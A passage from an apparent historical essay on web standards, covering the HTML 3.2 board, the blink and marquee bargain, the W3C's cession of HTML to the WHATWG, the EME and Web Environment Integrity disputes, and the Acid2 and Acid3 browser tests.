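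Prescod wanted the W3C instead to write a rigorous standard for the governments, universities and large companies that cared about such things, and to let the mass market do as it liked. Scott Preece asked him who would implement it, and argued that people should write down what they agree on before trying to agree on more. Another member, who posted as MegaZone, told Prescod that the companies would have ignored any new specification that didn't first acknowledge what authors were using. MegaZone added that he couldn't recall any questions about mathematics on the lists of the HTML Writers Guild, an association of web authors.

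The failure of HTML 3.0 supports Preece and MegaZone's view of the main browsers, which Prescod didn't really dispute. He thought the big companies would pick the features they liked from any specification, so the W3C might as well write a good one for the minority. His plan would probably have served specialists better, but it offered little to someone like Monson, who couldn't choose his readers' browsers.

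The argument about access continued into July. Altheim pointed out that the IETF had a public duty to respond to any valid draft, whereas the W3C's editor could decide what to do with outside comments. He thought this was appropriate for a consortium of companies, so long as people understood the difference. In the same exchange, Connolly wrote that the W3C did have formal processes, "though very little of it is public". He added that staff read the list and that the W3C sometimes invited people to meetings when their written work showed expertise. Outsiders could therefore influence HTML only if the W3C chose to listen. The limited guarantee of a response that November confirmed Altheim's description.

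### Crocker's figure of 15,000

Crocker almost certainly meant the price of the first three years of affiliate membership, which were compulsory. W3C's *Membership Fees* lists the lower rate as $5,000 a year until mid-2002, and Peeters (1999) quoted terms that gave affiliates the same benefits as full members.

The fee was a serious obstacle for small firms and charities, and for individuals. When a W3C employee encouraged Peeters to join, he replied that it was "a bit difficult for most individuals". An association of page authors could have afforded it more easily. The HTML Writers Guild had over 50,000 members when it joined the W3C in February 1998, the first association of web authors to do so (HTML Writers Guild, 1998). At the lower rate, membership would have cost about ten cents a year per member. The W3C had finished both HTML 3.2 and HTML 4.0 by the time the Guild joined.

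### PNG as a counterexample

Crocker's best argument was PNG, an image format he had helped develop. He wrote that its designers had finished a precise specification in four months, with public comment and without "a six-figure budget", and that more companies already supported it than supported any version of HTML 3. If he was right, open discussion alone couldn't explain why the IETF had been so slow with HTML.

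The comparison with PNG is limited, partly because, as Crocker noted, PNG began with the backing of the online service CompuServe and "a mob of folks angry with Unisys", the company that held a patent on the compression method in GIF, the format PNG was meant to replace. Its designers therefore wanted the same thing. They were also starting from scratch, whereas the people writing HTML had to deal with millions of existing pages and tags that several companies had already shipped. PNG shows that an open group can design a new format quickly when its members share a goal, but it is weaker evidence that such a group could have settled a dispute between Netscape and Microsoft.

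However, Crocker mainly complained about the lack of review. The board could have negotiated in private and still posted a draft to the list before the press announcement, as he suggested. The W3C came closer to this with its next version of HTML.

### Connolly's bet

Connolly had predicted that a modest standard would help the W3C get more ambitious ones adopted. The board started on those quickly. At its Toronto meeting in June 1996, it approved a plan for the next version of HTML that included style sheets, scripting, frames, OBJECT and better forms but still left mathematics for later.

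Vincent Quint, of the French institute that hosted the W3C in Europe, credited the board with two Recommendations from its first year, CSS1 and, four weeks later, HTML 3.2. CSS1 was the first version of Cascading Style Sheets, the language that lets an author set the appearance of every heading on a site in one place instead of putting a FONT tag around each one.

HTML 4.0 followed in 1997. W3C released a public working draft on 8 July, and Berners-Lee said the group that succeeded the board was making the web "more accessible, and more international" (*World Wide Web Consortium publishes Public Draft of HTML 4.0*, 1997). The new version added features for people with disabilities and support for more languages. Microsoft (1997) endorsed it the same day and promised support in a preview of Internet Explorer 4.0 later that month. W3C (1997) made it a Recommendation on 18 December.

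The W3C also benefited, growing from about 130 member organisations when it announced HTML 3.2 to 220 when it put HTML 4.0 to a vote (W3C, 1997). It had set out to attract members. When Khare reposted the PC Week report, he sorted passages from it under the W3C's publicity goals, one of which was "support/attract new members".

The Addison Wesley Longman history reports that in spring 1998 neither Netscape's browser nor Microsoft's fully implemented style sheets as the W3C had specified them, and OBJECT still had "pecularities". Connolly's bet had produced specifications and raised the W3C's standing, but readers could use only part of what had been specified.

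It is also hard to know how much of the progress came from HTML 3.2. The history places Microsoft's promise to support CSS in its account of a November 1995 meeting on style sheets, months before the announcement. The eight people from the Chicago meeting had published their OBJECT draft two weeks before the announcement. Prescod had predicted that browser makers would adopt specifications for tables, objects and style sheets whether or not HTML 3.2 existed, and then alter them, which fairly describes the situation in 1998. Regular meetings between the companies probably did more for OBJECT and CSS than the text of HTML 3.2 did. But although Netscape and Microsoft engineers had helped write the OBJECT specification, authors still couldn't rely on it two years later.

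## What did the agreement to leave out blink and marquee achieve?

The agreement kept two unpopular tags out of HTML 3.2 but changed very little in the browsers. According to the only first-hand account, Netscape agreed to leave out blink if Microsoft left out marquee. For years afterwards, Netscape's browser still made text blink and Microsoft's still made it scroll.

### Two unpopular tags

Text inside a blink tag flashes on and off. Lou Montulli, in *The Humble Origins of the HTML Blink Tag*, traces the tag to a conversation in a bar in the late summer of 1994, when he was an engineer at Netscape. He had earlier written Lynx, a text-only browser, and was sorry that it couldn't display most of the features Netscape was planning. The only text style it could display was blinking. His colleagues laughed at how absurd blinking text would look, and one of them went back to the office after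 midnight and built the tag.

Netscape shipped blink in Navigator 1.0 without documenting it. Montulli expected it to remain a harmless hidden joke, but page authors discovered it, and soon large advertisements were blinking. He maintains that he never wrote the code or seriously argued for the tag. He has some reason to play down his part, since many people blame him for it, but in a message from the time, Liebson (1996) recalled Netscape saying publicly that it had included blink by accident, which fits Montulli's account. Montulli also complains that readers had no way to turn blink off. That isn't quite right, since people in the same online discussion were sharing ways to do it, including editing the Windows registry.

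Marquee makes text scroll across the page. Microsoft introduced it in Internet Explorer 2.0, according to a table of browser support in CodeProject's *HTML*. By default, the text moves 6 pixels every 85 milliseconds, or about 70 pixels a second, and never stops, according to MDN's *&lt;marquee&gt; HTML marquee element*, a reference page from the makers of the Firefox browser. A web page's author can also make the text bounce from side to side.

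Engineers objected to blink early on. In March 1995, Kapoor (1995) defended his interest in the tag on a public mailing list after Michael Shiplett called it "crude" and invalid. Readers found both tags distracting. According to The History of the Web, a website, the tags also caused trouble for people with visual impairments or cognitive disabilities, and blink also caused trouble for people with epilepsy. The claims about visual impairments and cognitive disabilities are easy to believe, because someone who reads slowly may not finish a phrase before it vanishes. The claim about epilepsy is less certain. US federal accessibility rules now forbid flashing between 2 and 55 times a second, but Firefox's later version of blink flashed about once a second.

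Readers who needed the text to stay still had few good options. In 1998 Nir Dagan, an economist, wrote to Jacobs, who was correcting a W3C draft on accessible browsers (Jacobs, 1998). Dagan had found that a style sheet could stop the blinking in Netscape Communicator 4. But the browser didn't accept style sheets from readers, so only the page's author, who had usually chosen to make the text blink, could use this method.

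For blind readers, however, blink was a minor problem. Raman (1996), who used a talking computer, complained to the W3C board's mailing list about the "almost total inaccessibility" of Netscape's whole browser.

### The evidence for a bargain

Almost everything known about the deal comes from a short passage in the Addison Wesley Longman history. According to that passage, Netscape told a meeting of the W3C's Editorial Review Board that it would agree to remove blink only if Microsoft got rid of marquee, and "the deal was struck and both tags disappeared." Everyone involved, it adds, had always found both tags "slightly goofy". The passage gives no date and doesn't name the negotiators.

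Raggett co-wrote the history and edited HTML 3.2, so he was well placed to know. But he was writing for a general audience a year or two later, and the same chapter misdates the closing of the IETF group by nine months. Minutes of the board's meetings could show whether there was a trade, but none appear to be public. The nearest substitute is Raggett's summary of the June 1996 meeting in Toronto, but neither it nor the W3C announcement of HTML 3.2 mentions either tag. A set of lecture slides, *HTML 3.2*, lists both under the heading "Idiotic Tags are Officially Out", which confirms that the board omitted them but not that anyone made a trade.

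Later accounts of the deal add details but no new evidence. The History of the Web describes it as the first thing the board could agree on, but nothing in Raggett's chapter, which it lists as a source, supports this. Some accounts date the deal to February 1996, when the W3C formed the board.

The two companies may not have needed a bargain. Raggett's rule that browsers must already handle a setting compatibly would have excluded both tags anyway, because Internet Explorer didn't support blink and Netscape's browser didn't support marquee. Perhaps the board adopted the rule after the bargain, or the bargain was how Netscape and Microsoft got each other to accept the rule. It's hard to tell without a date for the meeting.

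### The bargain as a game

If the history is right, the companies faced a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each company scores 1 if the standard includes neither tag. Having its own tag in the standard adds 1, because its browser already complies and the rival has to catch up. Having the rival's tag in the standard subtracts 2, because it must build something it dislikes and the rival gets the credit.

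If both tags go in, each company gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If only blink goes in, Netscape gets 1 + 1 = 2 and Microsoft gets 1 − 2 = −1. Netscape's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Microsoft insists on marquee | Microsoft gives up marquee |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape insists on blink | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Netscape gives up blink | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Netscape does better by insisting on blink whatever Microsoft does. If Microsoft gives up marquee, Netscape gets 2 instead of 1, and if Microsoft insists, Netscape gets 0 instead of −1. The same is true for Microsoft. So when each company decides alone, both tags go in and each company gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both had dropped their tags. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

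A conditional offer solves this problem. Once Netscape says it will drop blink if and only if Microsoft drops marquee, Microsoft can no longer get 2. It can accept and get 1, or refuse and get 0, so it accepts. Netscape risks nothing by making the offer, because blink stays in if Microsoft refuses.

The offer could work only if each side trusted the other to carry it out, and a written standard made that easy. One editor could remove both tags in the same draft, and either company could check by searching the DTD for the tag names. If marquee had reappeared, Netscape could have demanded blink back before the W3C's members voted.

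The solution also depends on each company disliking its rival's tag more than it values its own. Suppose each company's own tag is worth 3 in the standard instead of 1. With both tags in, each company gets 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, which is more than the 1 it gets with both out. Neither would want the deal, however easy it was to check. Blink was probably worth very little to Netscape, which hadn't documented it. Montulli, one of Netscape's main representatives in the HTML negotiations, thought of the tag as a joke.

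### What browsers did afterwards

The history's statement that both tags disappeared is true only of the standard. Its wording does not make clear whether the companies also promised to remove the tags from their browsers. If they did, neither kept the promise. Microsoft's archived support article *Page Viewed in Internet Explorer Does Not Blink*, which covers versions up to 5.0, told users that blink was specific to Netscape and that Internet Explorer supported marquee. Netscape Communicator 4, which Dagan tested in 1998, still made text blink.

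Other companies on the board didn't treat HTML 3.2 as a limit on their products either. In the W3C announcement, Murray Maloney of SoftQuad welcomed the new version and said his company's editing program would keep supporting "vendor-specific extensions" alongside it. According to the Addison Wesley Longman history, Netscape believed that companies had to move ahead of the standards process and that the market would turn popular features into standards.

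A deal to remove the tags from browsers would have been harder to keep. Anyone could have checked compliance by opening a test page in the rival's browser, but the companies released new versions at different times, so one would have had to remove its tag first. Removing a tag also changes how existing pages look, whereas leaving it out of the standard does not.

Marquee spread after the deal. CodeProject's table shows support for it in Firefox 1.0, Safari 1.2, Opera 7.2 and Chrome 1.0. Firefox descends from Netscape's browser, so Netscape's successors supported Microsoft's tag as well as their own.

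Blink lasted in Firefox until 2013. About a decade earlier, jonasj had asked Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, to remove it in *Kill &lt;blink&gt;*. He was annoyed that the W3C's own page about style sheets used the tag as a joke. Mozilla declined. Later, Opera, the only other browser that still made text blink, announced that it was switching to an engine that didn't. In *Drop only blink effect from text-decoration*, Masayuki Nakano of Mozilla, posting as masayuki, argued that Firefox would soon be alone in supporting the effect. He also cited its accessibility problems and the untidy code behind it. Mozilla removed the tag in Firefox 23 in August 2013 and announced this in its release notes between a pair of blink tags.

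Nakano's proposal caused more argument over CSS, which had its own blink setting. Daniel Glazman, co-chair of the W3C's CSS group, was happy to see the HTML tag go but thought it too early to remove the setting, which was still part of a W3C standard. Others pointed out that CSS 2.1 allowed browsers to recognise the setting without making the text blink, and Firefox did so. Pieters (2013), who worked for Opera, insisted that browsers hadn't dropped support for the setting but had "just stopped blinking". Browsers that had for years supported a tag left out of the HTML standard were now conforming to the CSS standard while ignoring an effect it included.

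Marquee has since gained a place in the HTML standard, which is now maintained by the WHATWG, a group that browser makers founded in 2004. WHATWG's *Obsolete features* lists both blink and marquee as "entirely obsolete" and forbids authors to use them, but it specifies in detail how browsers must handle marquee. For example, if an author sets a delay of less than 60 milliseconds between movements, the browser must use 60 unless the author has added a setting to override this. Marquee probably has these instructions, and blink doesn't, because several browsers support marquee and old pages still contain it, so browser makers need to agree on how it behaves. The board postponed that work by some years when it left marquee out.

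### Frames and FONT

Dislike alone did not keep a tag out of HTML 3.2. FONT, like blink, began as a Netscape tag, according to *HTML Wars*, a slide from the British university group UKOLN. Engineers disliked FONT too. The Addison Wesley Longman history describes academics protesting that text colours and typefaces had no place in a language meant to describe how a document is organised. But a great many authors used FONT, and the board included it.

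The board also left out frames, but only until the next version, so Netscape hadn't given them up in the agreement. Frames let a site keep its menu on the screen while the rest of the page changed, and many authors found this useful enough to build whole sites around them. According to Chidlow's *The HTML Elements Time Forgot*, they were also bad for accessibility and made it hard to link to a particular part of a site. Browsers still support them, although the WHATWG classes them as obsolete along with blink and marquee.

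If a browser ignores marquee, the reader still sees the text, but it doesn't scroll, whereas if it ignores frames, the reader may get an empty page unless the author has supplied an alternative. Prescod (1996) made this distinction in July, when he wrote that marquee and background sounds "are one thing" but frames and OBJECT "are another". He thought Microsoft couldn't yet introduce structural tags of its own, because too few authors would use any that Netscape didn't support. He expected only the market leader, then Netscape, to ignore standards.

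Being first with a structural feature was therefore a considerable advantage. In a news story from that summer, *The big guy vows to play by the rules*, the newsletter editor Jerry Michalski said that Netscape published its specifications only when it released the tools that used them, which gave it "a lovely window of opportunity" before anyone else could catch up.

Rivals could also agree to add something when they all stood to gain. *Inserting multimedia objects into HTML3* (Kindel, Montulli and colleagues, 1995), an earlier paper from the same group as the OBJECT draft, had proposed a similar shared tag by December 1995. Lilley (1996) explained the following month that this work had moved faster than mathematics because the companies were all doing the same thing in incompatible ways and each stood to gain from a common method, whereas only some of them saw a need for equations. None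 of them had to give up a lead over the others to sign the draft or to drop blink or marquee. Frames did give Netscape a lead, and the blink deal is no evidence that Netscape would have given them up in exchange for anything.

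## Did the browser makers capture the W3C?

Browser makers won control of HTML after 1997, mainly by leaving the W3C. In 2004 the consortium's other members outvoted them, so they set up a rival group, the WHATWG. In 2019 the W3C agreed to let that group write the standard. This is hard to call capture, because the W3C had turned the browser makers down and its own plan for HTML had failed. The case for capture is stronger for video copy protection, which the W3C approved in 2017 despite objections from many members, although film studios wanted it too.

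### XHTML and the vote of June 2004

After HTML 4.0, the W3C planned to move the web to XHTML, a version of HTML that follows the rules of XML, a stricter general-purpose format. In HTML an author can write `<img src=cat.gif>` and the browser will still display the image. XHTML requires quotation marks around the file name and a slash before the closing bracket. Programs can process strict pages more easily, but authors had little reason to rewrite pages that already worked. According to *Reinventing HTML*, a blog post, the W3C left HTML itself untouched from December 1999.

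In June 2004 the W3C held a workshop in San Jose on web applications, pages that behave like programs. Mozilla and Opera wanted to extend HTML in small steps that existing browsers could handle. Others wanted to build on XHTML and newer formats. About 60 people attended, and W3C (2004) published the results of the straw polls:

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Combine existing W3C formats, mainly for mobile devices | 19 | 0 |
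| Set up a group to study what web applications need | 23 | 2 |
| Extend HTML, CSS and the interface that scripts use to change a page | 8 | 11 |
| Extend HTML and CSS only | 8 | 14 |

The last two polls were on versions of the Mozilla and Opera idea that Ian Hickson of Opera put forward. The polls weren't binding, but the W3C said it didn't intend to put resources into the idea beyond its existing groups' work.

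Hickson wrote afterwards that every browser maker in the room had favoured some form of the proposal but the other members "easily out-numbered" them. His comments are in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, with those of two Mozilla engineers. He also reported that on one day the only sustained, spontaneous applause came when someone suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plans.

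If the browser makers had captured the W3C, it probably wouldn't have voted this way. Its membership was broader than that of the small board behind HTML 3.2, so companies that didn't make browsers could decide what browsers should do next. But those companies had no way to get the work done. Hickson asked whether the browser makers should develop their ideas in public and submit them to a standards body once they had working versions. The browser makers founded the WHATWG that year and did roughly that.

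### How the W3C gave HTML up

By October 2006 Berners-Lee had conceded that the attempt to switch the world to XML "didn't work", largely because browsers displayed untidy pages without reporting errors. In April 2007, Maciej Stachowiak of Apple sent the W3C's new HTML group a proposal to adopt the WHATWG's draft, HTML5, as its starting point. Connolly, who had chaired the 1996 board and now co-chaired this group, copied people from Mozilla and Opera into his reply.

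The group put the question to its participants, and 102 of them answered. In May 2007 Connolly reported "a critical mass of support", "though not quite consensus", and the W3C went ahead. *The W3C's next-generation HTML specification* (Gregorio, 2007) records that the W3C named the new version HTML 5 and welcomed Hickson and Apple's David Hyatt as editors. Hickson had lost the vote in San Jose less than three years earlier.

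The W3C closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009 and split the editing of HTML with the WHATWG in 2012, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019). Two versions of the standard then diverged. In April 2018, all four leading browser makers opposed the W3C's new version of the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface that scripts use to change a page, according to a ZDNet report quoted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019).

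The W3C settled the matter in a memorandum with the WHATWG on 28 May 2019. It explained that having two specifications that each claimed to be the standard was generally harmful to the community. Under the terms (W3C, 2019), the WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM, and the W3C stopped work on its own next versions of both. The W3C reviews snapshots of the WHATWG's text and can endorse them as Recommendations.

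The memorandum also set out what happens when someone objects to a snapshot:

1. The W3C's HTML group tries to resolve the objection with the WHATWG's editors.
2. If that fails, it takes the dispute to the WHATWG's steering group.
3. It looks for a way round the problem, such as a separate extension, and may ask the W3C's technical architecture group for advice.
4. The W3C's Director rules on the objection.

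If the Director upheld the objection, the W3C could appeal again to the steering group, refuse to endorse the snapshot, or publish a companion document. As a last resort it could publish its own version, and the WHATWG could then end the agreement. Either side can also leave on nine months' notice. Since 2023 a council drawn mainly from the W3C's elected boards has ruled on formal objections instead of the Director, but it has no more power over the WHATWG's text than the Director had.

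So the W3C can withhold its endorsement from HTML but can't change what HTML contains. Even its own specifications have to cite the WHATWG's version. The W3C extended the arrangement to further specifications two years later (W3C, 2021).

### Who decides at the WHATWG

In some ways the WHATWG is more open than the W3C was in 1996. Anyone can propose a change without paying a fee, and discussion is public. Contributors must promise to license any relevant patents free of charge. An editor writes each standard and decides which proposals go in.

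WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) gives "final say in all matters" to a steering group above the editors. The group's members are Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. A member must develop and widely distribute a major browser engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the reader sees. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. They settle most other matters by consensus or, if someone asks for a vote, by a two-thirds majority, which is three of the four members. Wilson (2019), of Google, told the W3C that the steering group appoints the editors and can override or remove them, but that doing so would be "somewhat catastrophic" and that editors normally work by consensus.

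The rule on implementer support probably matters more from day to day. WHATWG's working rules require implementer support for every substantive change, and support from at least two implementers for a new feature. They also strongly recommend that no implementer have a serious objection. WHATWG's checklist for changes to HTML is a little stricter, and says a change should have two interested implementers "and none opposed". Supporting a feature doesn't commit an implementer to building it. In *Working mode*, Van Kesteren calls the requirements for tests and implementer support the biggest change since 2004.

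A charity for blind people could design a better way to describe charts, write the text itself, answer every technical objection and persuade the editor, but the feature would still stay out if only one browser maker was interested. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* advises anyone who disagrees with an editor to present evidence that the standard misdescribes how browsers work now or soon will. Showing that browsers work badly for some readers doesn't obviously meet that test, and the last appeal goes to the browser makers.

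This is hard to reconcile with the ranking that puts users and page authors ahead of browser makers. *The Unbearable Lightness of HTML5* (2012) complained that Hickson, whose decisions were final at the time, did not have to put web developers' recommendations above a browser maker's. People can now appeal decisions to the steering group, but its members are all browser makers.

### The implementation veto

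Hickson accepted the ranking but explained why it didn't settle much. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2008), he wrote that browser makers would ignore anything they disagreed with, and that when they did, "we're just fiction writers". Hickson (2009) said that implementers would always have "the ultimate veto" unless the W3C gained some power to enforce its standards.

A browser maker doesn't need most of the market to have a veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is worth 1 to a page's author for each reader whose browser supports it and costs 4 for each reader who gets a broken page. If a share *s* of readers use browsers without the feature, the author's average gain per reader is

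(1 − *s*) − 4*s* = 1 − 5*s*.

The feature is worth using only if *s* is below 20%. A browser maker with a quarter of readers could therefore stop authors from using it by not building it, even if every rival had. If the page still works without the feature, as it does without marquee, using it does almost no harm and the browser maker loses most of its veto.

Pages couldn't easily do without video, but in 2009 Hickson gave up trying to name a codec, a method of compressing video, that every browser must support. As the programmer Simon Willison summarised it, Apple wouldn't implement Theora because it lacked hardware support and its patent position was uncertain, while the open-source browsers couldn't support the main alternative, H.264, because of the cost of licences. Both objections were reasonable, and each was enough to block a common format. HTML5 therefore required neither codec,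 and sites that wanted to reach everyone had to deal with the difference between browsers.

People also gave way before a company had refused anything. In a 2010 discussion of the veto, one participant said Mozilla had kept a database feature out of HTML by saying it wouldn't build it. Shaver, who spoke for Mozilla's side, replied that the feature had been dropped before Mozilla was certain of its position. If he was right, Mozilla had influenced the standard without making a decision. He also worried that refusing to implement a feature shaped a specification more efficiently than giving technical reasons. Tab Atkins answered in *Technical Parity with W3C HTML Spec* (2010) that such a refusal "makes you look like a jackass, but it would work", and that no standards body could change this.

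The veto has limits. O'Callahan, a browser engineer, recalled that many of his colleagues doubted the value of a standard for animated graphics but built it anyway, mainly because of pressure from specifications and tests. Nobody had flatly refused to build it, though. He thought it was right to use specifications this way, and asked whether everyone would really throw out HTML5 if Microsoft announced that it hated the standard.

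The XHTML dispute shows how the browser makers' veto and their threat to leave worked together. They could have stayed at the W3C and declined to build XHTML 2, but that would have left web authors with an ageing HTML and no successor. The WHATWG provided one. By 2007 the W3C had to choose between adopting the WHATWG's draft and competing with it, and the companies whose support it needed already backed the WHATWG's draft. Hickson later called XHTML 2 an extreme example of a group that hadn't taken into account who would have to implement its work.

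### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is an interface that lets a web page play copy-protected video. A site sends encrypted video, and the browser passes it to a content decryption module, usually closed software, which unlocks it on the publisher's terms. EME standardises how the page communicates with the module but doesn't define the module itself. Before EME, viewers generally had to install a separate plugin.

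The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, objected when the W3C took on the project in 2013 and later proposed a compromise. US law forbids people to break copy protection even when they don't infringe copyright, so a researcher who looks for security flaws in a decryption module risks a lawsuit. Under EFF's proposed covenant, W3C members would have promised not to use such laws over EME unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement, so studios could still have sued pirates. In its resignation letter, EFF said the covenant would also have protected people who adapt videos for disabled viewers or archive the web.

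Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) gives his response to seven objections:

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| Too little protection for users | Editor gathered the privacy and security requirements in one place; the specification can't fully enforce them |
| Hard to support in free software | Addressed; browsers may leave EME out |
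| Decryption modules left undefined | Overruled for this version |
| No covenant for researchers | Overruled as the request of a minority of members |
| Harder to adapt for disabled people | EME found better than existing methods; text on captions clarified |
| Harder for new browsers to compete | Addressed; some recent entrants already supported EME |
| Harder to archive films | Agreed with the concern, but ruled it out of scope |

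EFF appealed, arguing that the W3C had never asked its members to vote on the covenant, so the Director couldn't properly overrule their objections (EFF, 2017). Mercier (2017), of the W3C's staff, announced that more than 5% of members had backed a vote on the appeal. EFF called this the first appeal against the Director in the W3C's history.

Members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, or 65% of those who took a side, with 20 abstentions (W3C, 2017). The W3C had more than 400 members, so fewer than half took part. The ballot was on whether to publish EME, so members couldn't vote for EME with a covenant. Individual votes were confidential by default (Techdirt, *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved*, 2017), so the public couldn't check how each browser maker had voted. EFF resigned when the W3C published the standard that September.

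Berners-Lee had defended EME that February in W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017). He wrote that the W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything". He argued that if the W3C refused EME, browser makers would build the interface elsewhere, or film companies would move viewers to apps that could track them more closely. A browser could at least isolate the decryption module from the rest of the computer. He admitted that the specification didn't define how well this isolation had to protect the user, although Firefox and Chrome both isolated the module.

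A reader's comment under the post quoted a reply from Zak Rogoff of the campaign Defective by Design. Rogoff accepted that a refusal wouldn't have stopped copy protection at once. But he thought it would have weakened copy protection's public standing and would have warned Netflix, Microsoft, Apple and Google that a prominent figure would oppose them.

Neither argument deals directly with the covenant. EFF had agreed to stop opposing EME if the W3C attached a condition to it, and the W3C already attached a similar one to its standards by requiring participants to license essential patents free of charge. Berners-Lee said that an attempt to delay EME until the working group agreed to protect researchers had failed, partly because EME gave the W3C too little leverage. He also pointed out that the companies in the group weren't necessarily the ones likely to sue, which was a real weakness in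 a promise from the group alone. But the Motion Picture Association of America and NBCUniversal were W3C members, so a promise required of every member would have covered at least some likely plaintiffs, unless they left.

Jeff Jaffe, the W3C's chief executive, argued in *Reflections on the EME debate* that critics had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility even without winning the covenant. The changes in the Director's decision partly support his claim. EFF replied that people could not enjoy many of those benefits without the legal right to work on protected video.

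Carpenter and Moss's test gives a mixed result. Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, had supported efforts to protect researchers, so he saw a public interest in protecting them, but the W3C published the standard without that protection. EFF blamed large corporate members for rejecting every meaningful compromise. If EFF was right, this looks like weak capture, because the rules were worse than they might have been but viewers may still have been better off than with plugins. However, EFF was the losing party, and its letter is the main evidence of what the companies did. Film studios, music companies and Netflix also benefited, so it would be wrong to attribute the result to browser makers alone.

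### Web Environment Integrity

In May 2023 a Google engineer, Ben Wiser, announced plans for Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website check whether a visitor's device and software were trustworthy. An "attester", usually the maker of the operating system, would issue a signed token that the site could verify. Google (2023) said this would help sites detect fraud without identifying users by the characteristics of their devices. Critics saw it as copy protection for websites. A site could have blocked any browser that the attester wouldn't vouch for, including a new competitor.

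Google withdrew the proposal that November "after carefully considering all your feedback" and said it would remove the code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It kept a narrower experiment for WebView, the component that displays web pages inside Android apps.

So outsiders can stop the largest browser maker, but the W3C deserves little of the credit, because Google gave way to public criticism before the W3C had to decide anything. Google had discussed the idea in one of the W3C's community groups in April. In August Philippe Le Hégaret of the W3C, posting as plehegar (2023), published a statement titled *Web Environment Integrity has no standing at W3C*. The same month Moon (2023) corrected a press report that the W3C's technical architecture group had sent Google its comments; the group had done nothing official.

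Apple had already shipped a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes The Register's view that Apple's version was arguably less worrying because far fewer people used Safari than Chrome. Google's size made its proposal more dangerous and probably helped its critics get attention.

### Relevance and the power to refuse

The best defence of the W3C is still Sink's argument about 1996, that a group without Netscape and Microsoft was doomed to irrelevance. Sink also thought the move to the W3C was eventually "A Good Thing". The XHTML years support him, because the W3C spent them on a plan that the browser makers didn't share, and most page authors ignored the result. HTML5 gave authors something they could use, and after the browser makers won in 2019, authors also had one standard instead of two competing ones.

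The best reply is that a body that stays relevant on these terms can't refuse its most powerful members anything they care about. Berners-Lee came close to saying this when he compared the W3C to King Canute, who knew he couldn't command the tide. If the W3C will approve whatever browser makers would otherwise build elsewhere, its approval is weak evidence that a feature is good for the public.

Sink's argument is strongest when a standard requires browser makers to build something, because nobody can make them do it, and weaker when they want something from the standards body. Companies had built EME into their browsers by 2017 and still spent years seeking the W3C's endorsement, so they must have valued it. The W3C could have asked for more in return, at the risk that the companies would publish EME without its endorsement. The covenant was a fairly easy way to find out how much they valued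 that endorsement.

The W3C's bargaining position is weaker now that the WHATWG controls HTML and there are fewer browser makers to play off against one another. In 2017 the WHATWG counted four major engines, one from each member of its steering group. Its checklist for HTML changes now names three: Chromium, Mozilla's Gecko and WebKit, which Apple uses in Safari. Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium but still has its seat on the steering group, according to the WHATWG's list of representatives. A new feature now needs support from at least two of the three engine makers, and under the stricter wording of the checklist any one of them can block it.

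A fourth browser engine may be coming. Willison noted the first alpha release (an early test version) of the Ladybird browser on 23 November 2026. Its developers could join the steering group only if Ladybird gained a substantial share of the market and all four existing members agreed.

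## Who writes the tests that browsers are judged by?

Browser makers write the best-known tests themselves, and increasingly write them together. In 2005 and 2008 a campaign group published tests that every major browser failed, and between 2007 and 2012 Apple, Mozilla and Google each published their own speed tests. Writing tests jointly has made it harder for one company to favour itself, but it also lets any company involved keep out a test that its browser would fail.

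These tests are more like AI evaluations than HTML is. They give a browser a score that reviewers can compare with a rival's, whereas a specification sets out what a company should build. The company then has a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest, even if that does nothing for the people who use the browser.

### Acid2 and Acid3

The Web Standards Project launched Acid2 on 13 April 2005, a web page that shows a face if the browser correctly handles certain features of HTML, CSS and PNG images. Internet Explorer, Firefox, Opera and Safari all failed the test, according to the launch notice, *Acid2* (Web Standards Project, 2005).

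The campaigners weren't entirely independent of the browser makers. Håkon Wium Lie, chief technology officer of Microsoft's competitor Opera, had asked them to host the test (Web Standards Project, 2005). He and the campaigners presented it as a way to get Microsoft to support more of CSS in Internet Explorer 7, though the test didn't make Opera's own browser look good either.

A development version of Safari passed Acid2 14 days after the test's launch. According to the Web Standards Project's *Buzz Archives*, the first released browser to pass was also a version of Safari, which came out on 31 October. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer 8 and Acid2* reports that Internet Explorer first drew the face correctly on 12 December 2007, 32 months after the launch. Dean Hachamovitch, who ran the Internet Explorer team, was pleased but pointed out that Acid2 wasn't a standard and reflected what "one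 particular group of smart people" thought important.

Acid3 followed on 3 March 2008, with 100 small tests, mostly of scripts and the DOM. Its designer was Hickson, who was already editing HTML5. He asked the public to contribute the last 16 tests, on conditions that van Kesteren (2008) and a commenter on Resig's *Acid3 Tackles ECMAScript* (2008) set out:

- a specification from 2004 or earlier had to justify the test;
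- that specification had to have reached a late stage at the W3C or a similar body;
- Firefox, Opera or Safari had to fail the test.

The last condition ruled out anything that only Internet Explorer got wrong. In a passage Willison quotes, Shaver of Mozilla said this was perhaps "a twisted attempt at fairness". He thought the tests should instead be fair to the web, and cover whatever would help it most if every browser complied.

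In *Teaching to the test*, Baron (2008) worked out how browsers would have scored on Acid3 in April 2007, when, as far as he could find, someone first reported an Acid3 failure to a browser maker. Firefox 2 got 52 or 53 out of 100, Opera 9.2 got 46, Safari 3 got 39 and Internet Explorer 7 got 12. He argued that scores from before the companies knew what was being tested reveal more about their long-term commitment to standards. Baron worked on Firefox, which came first on this measure, but his reasoning would hold whichever browser had won.

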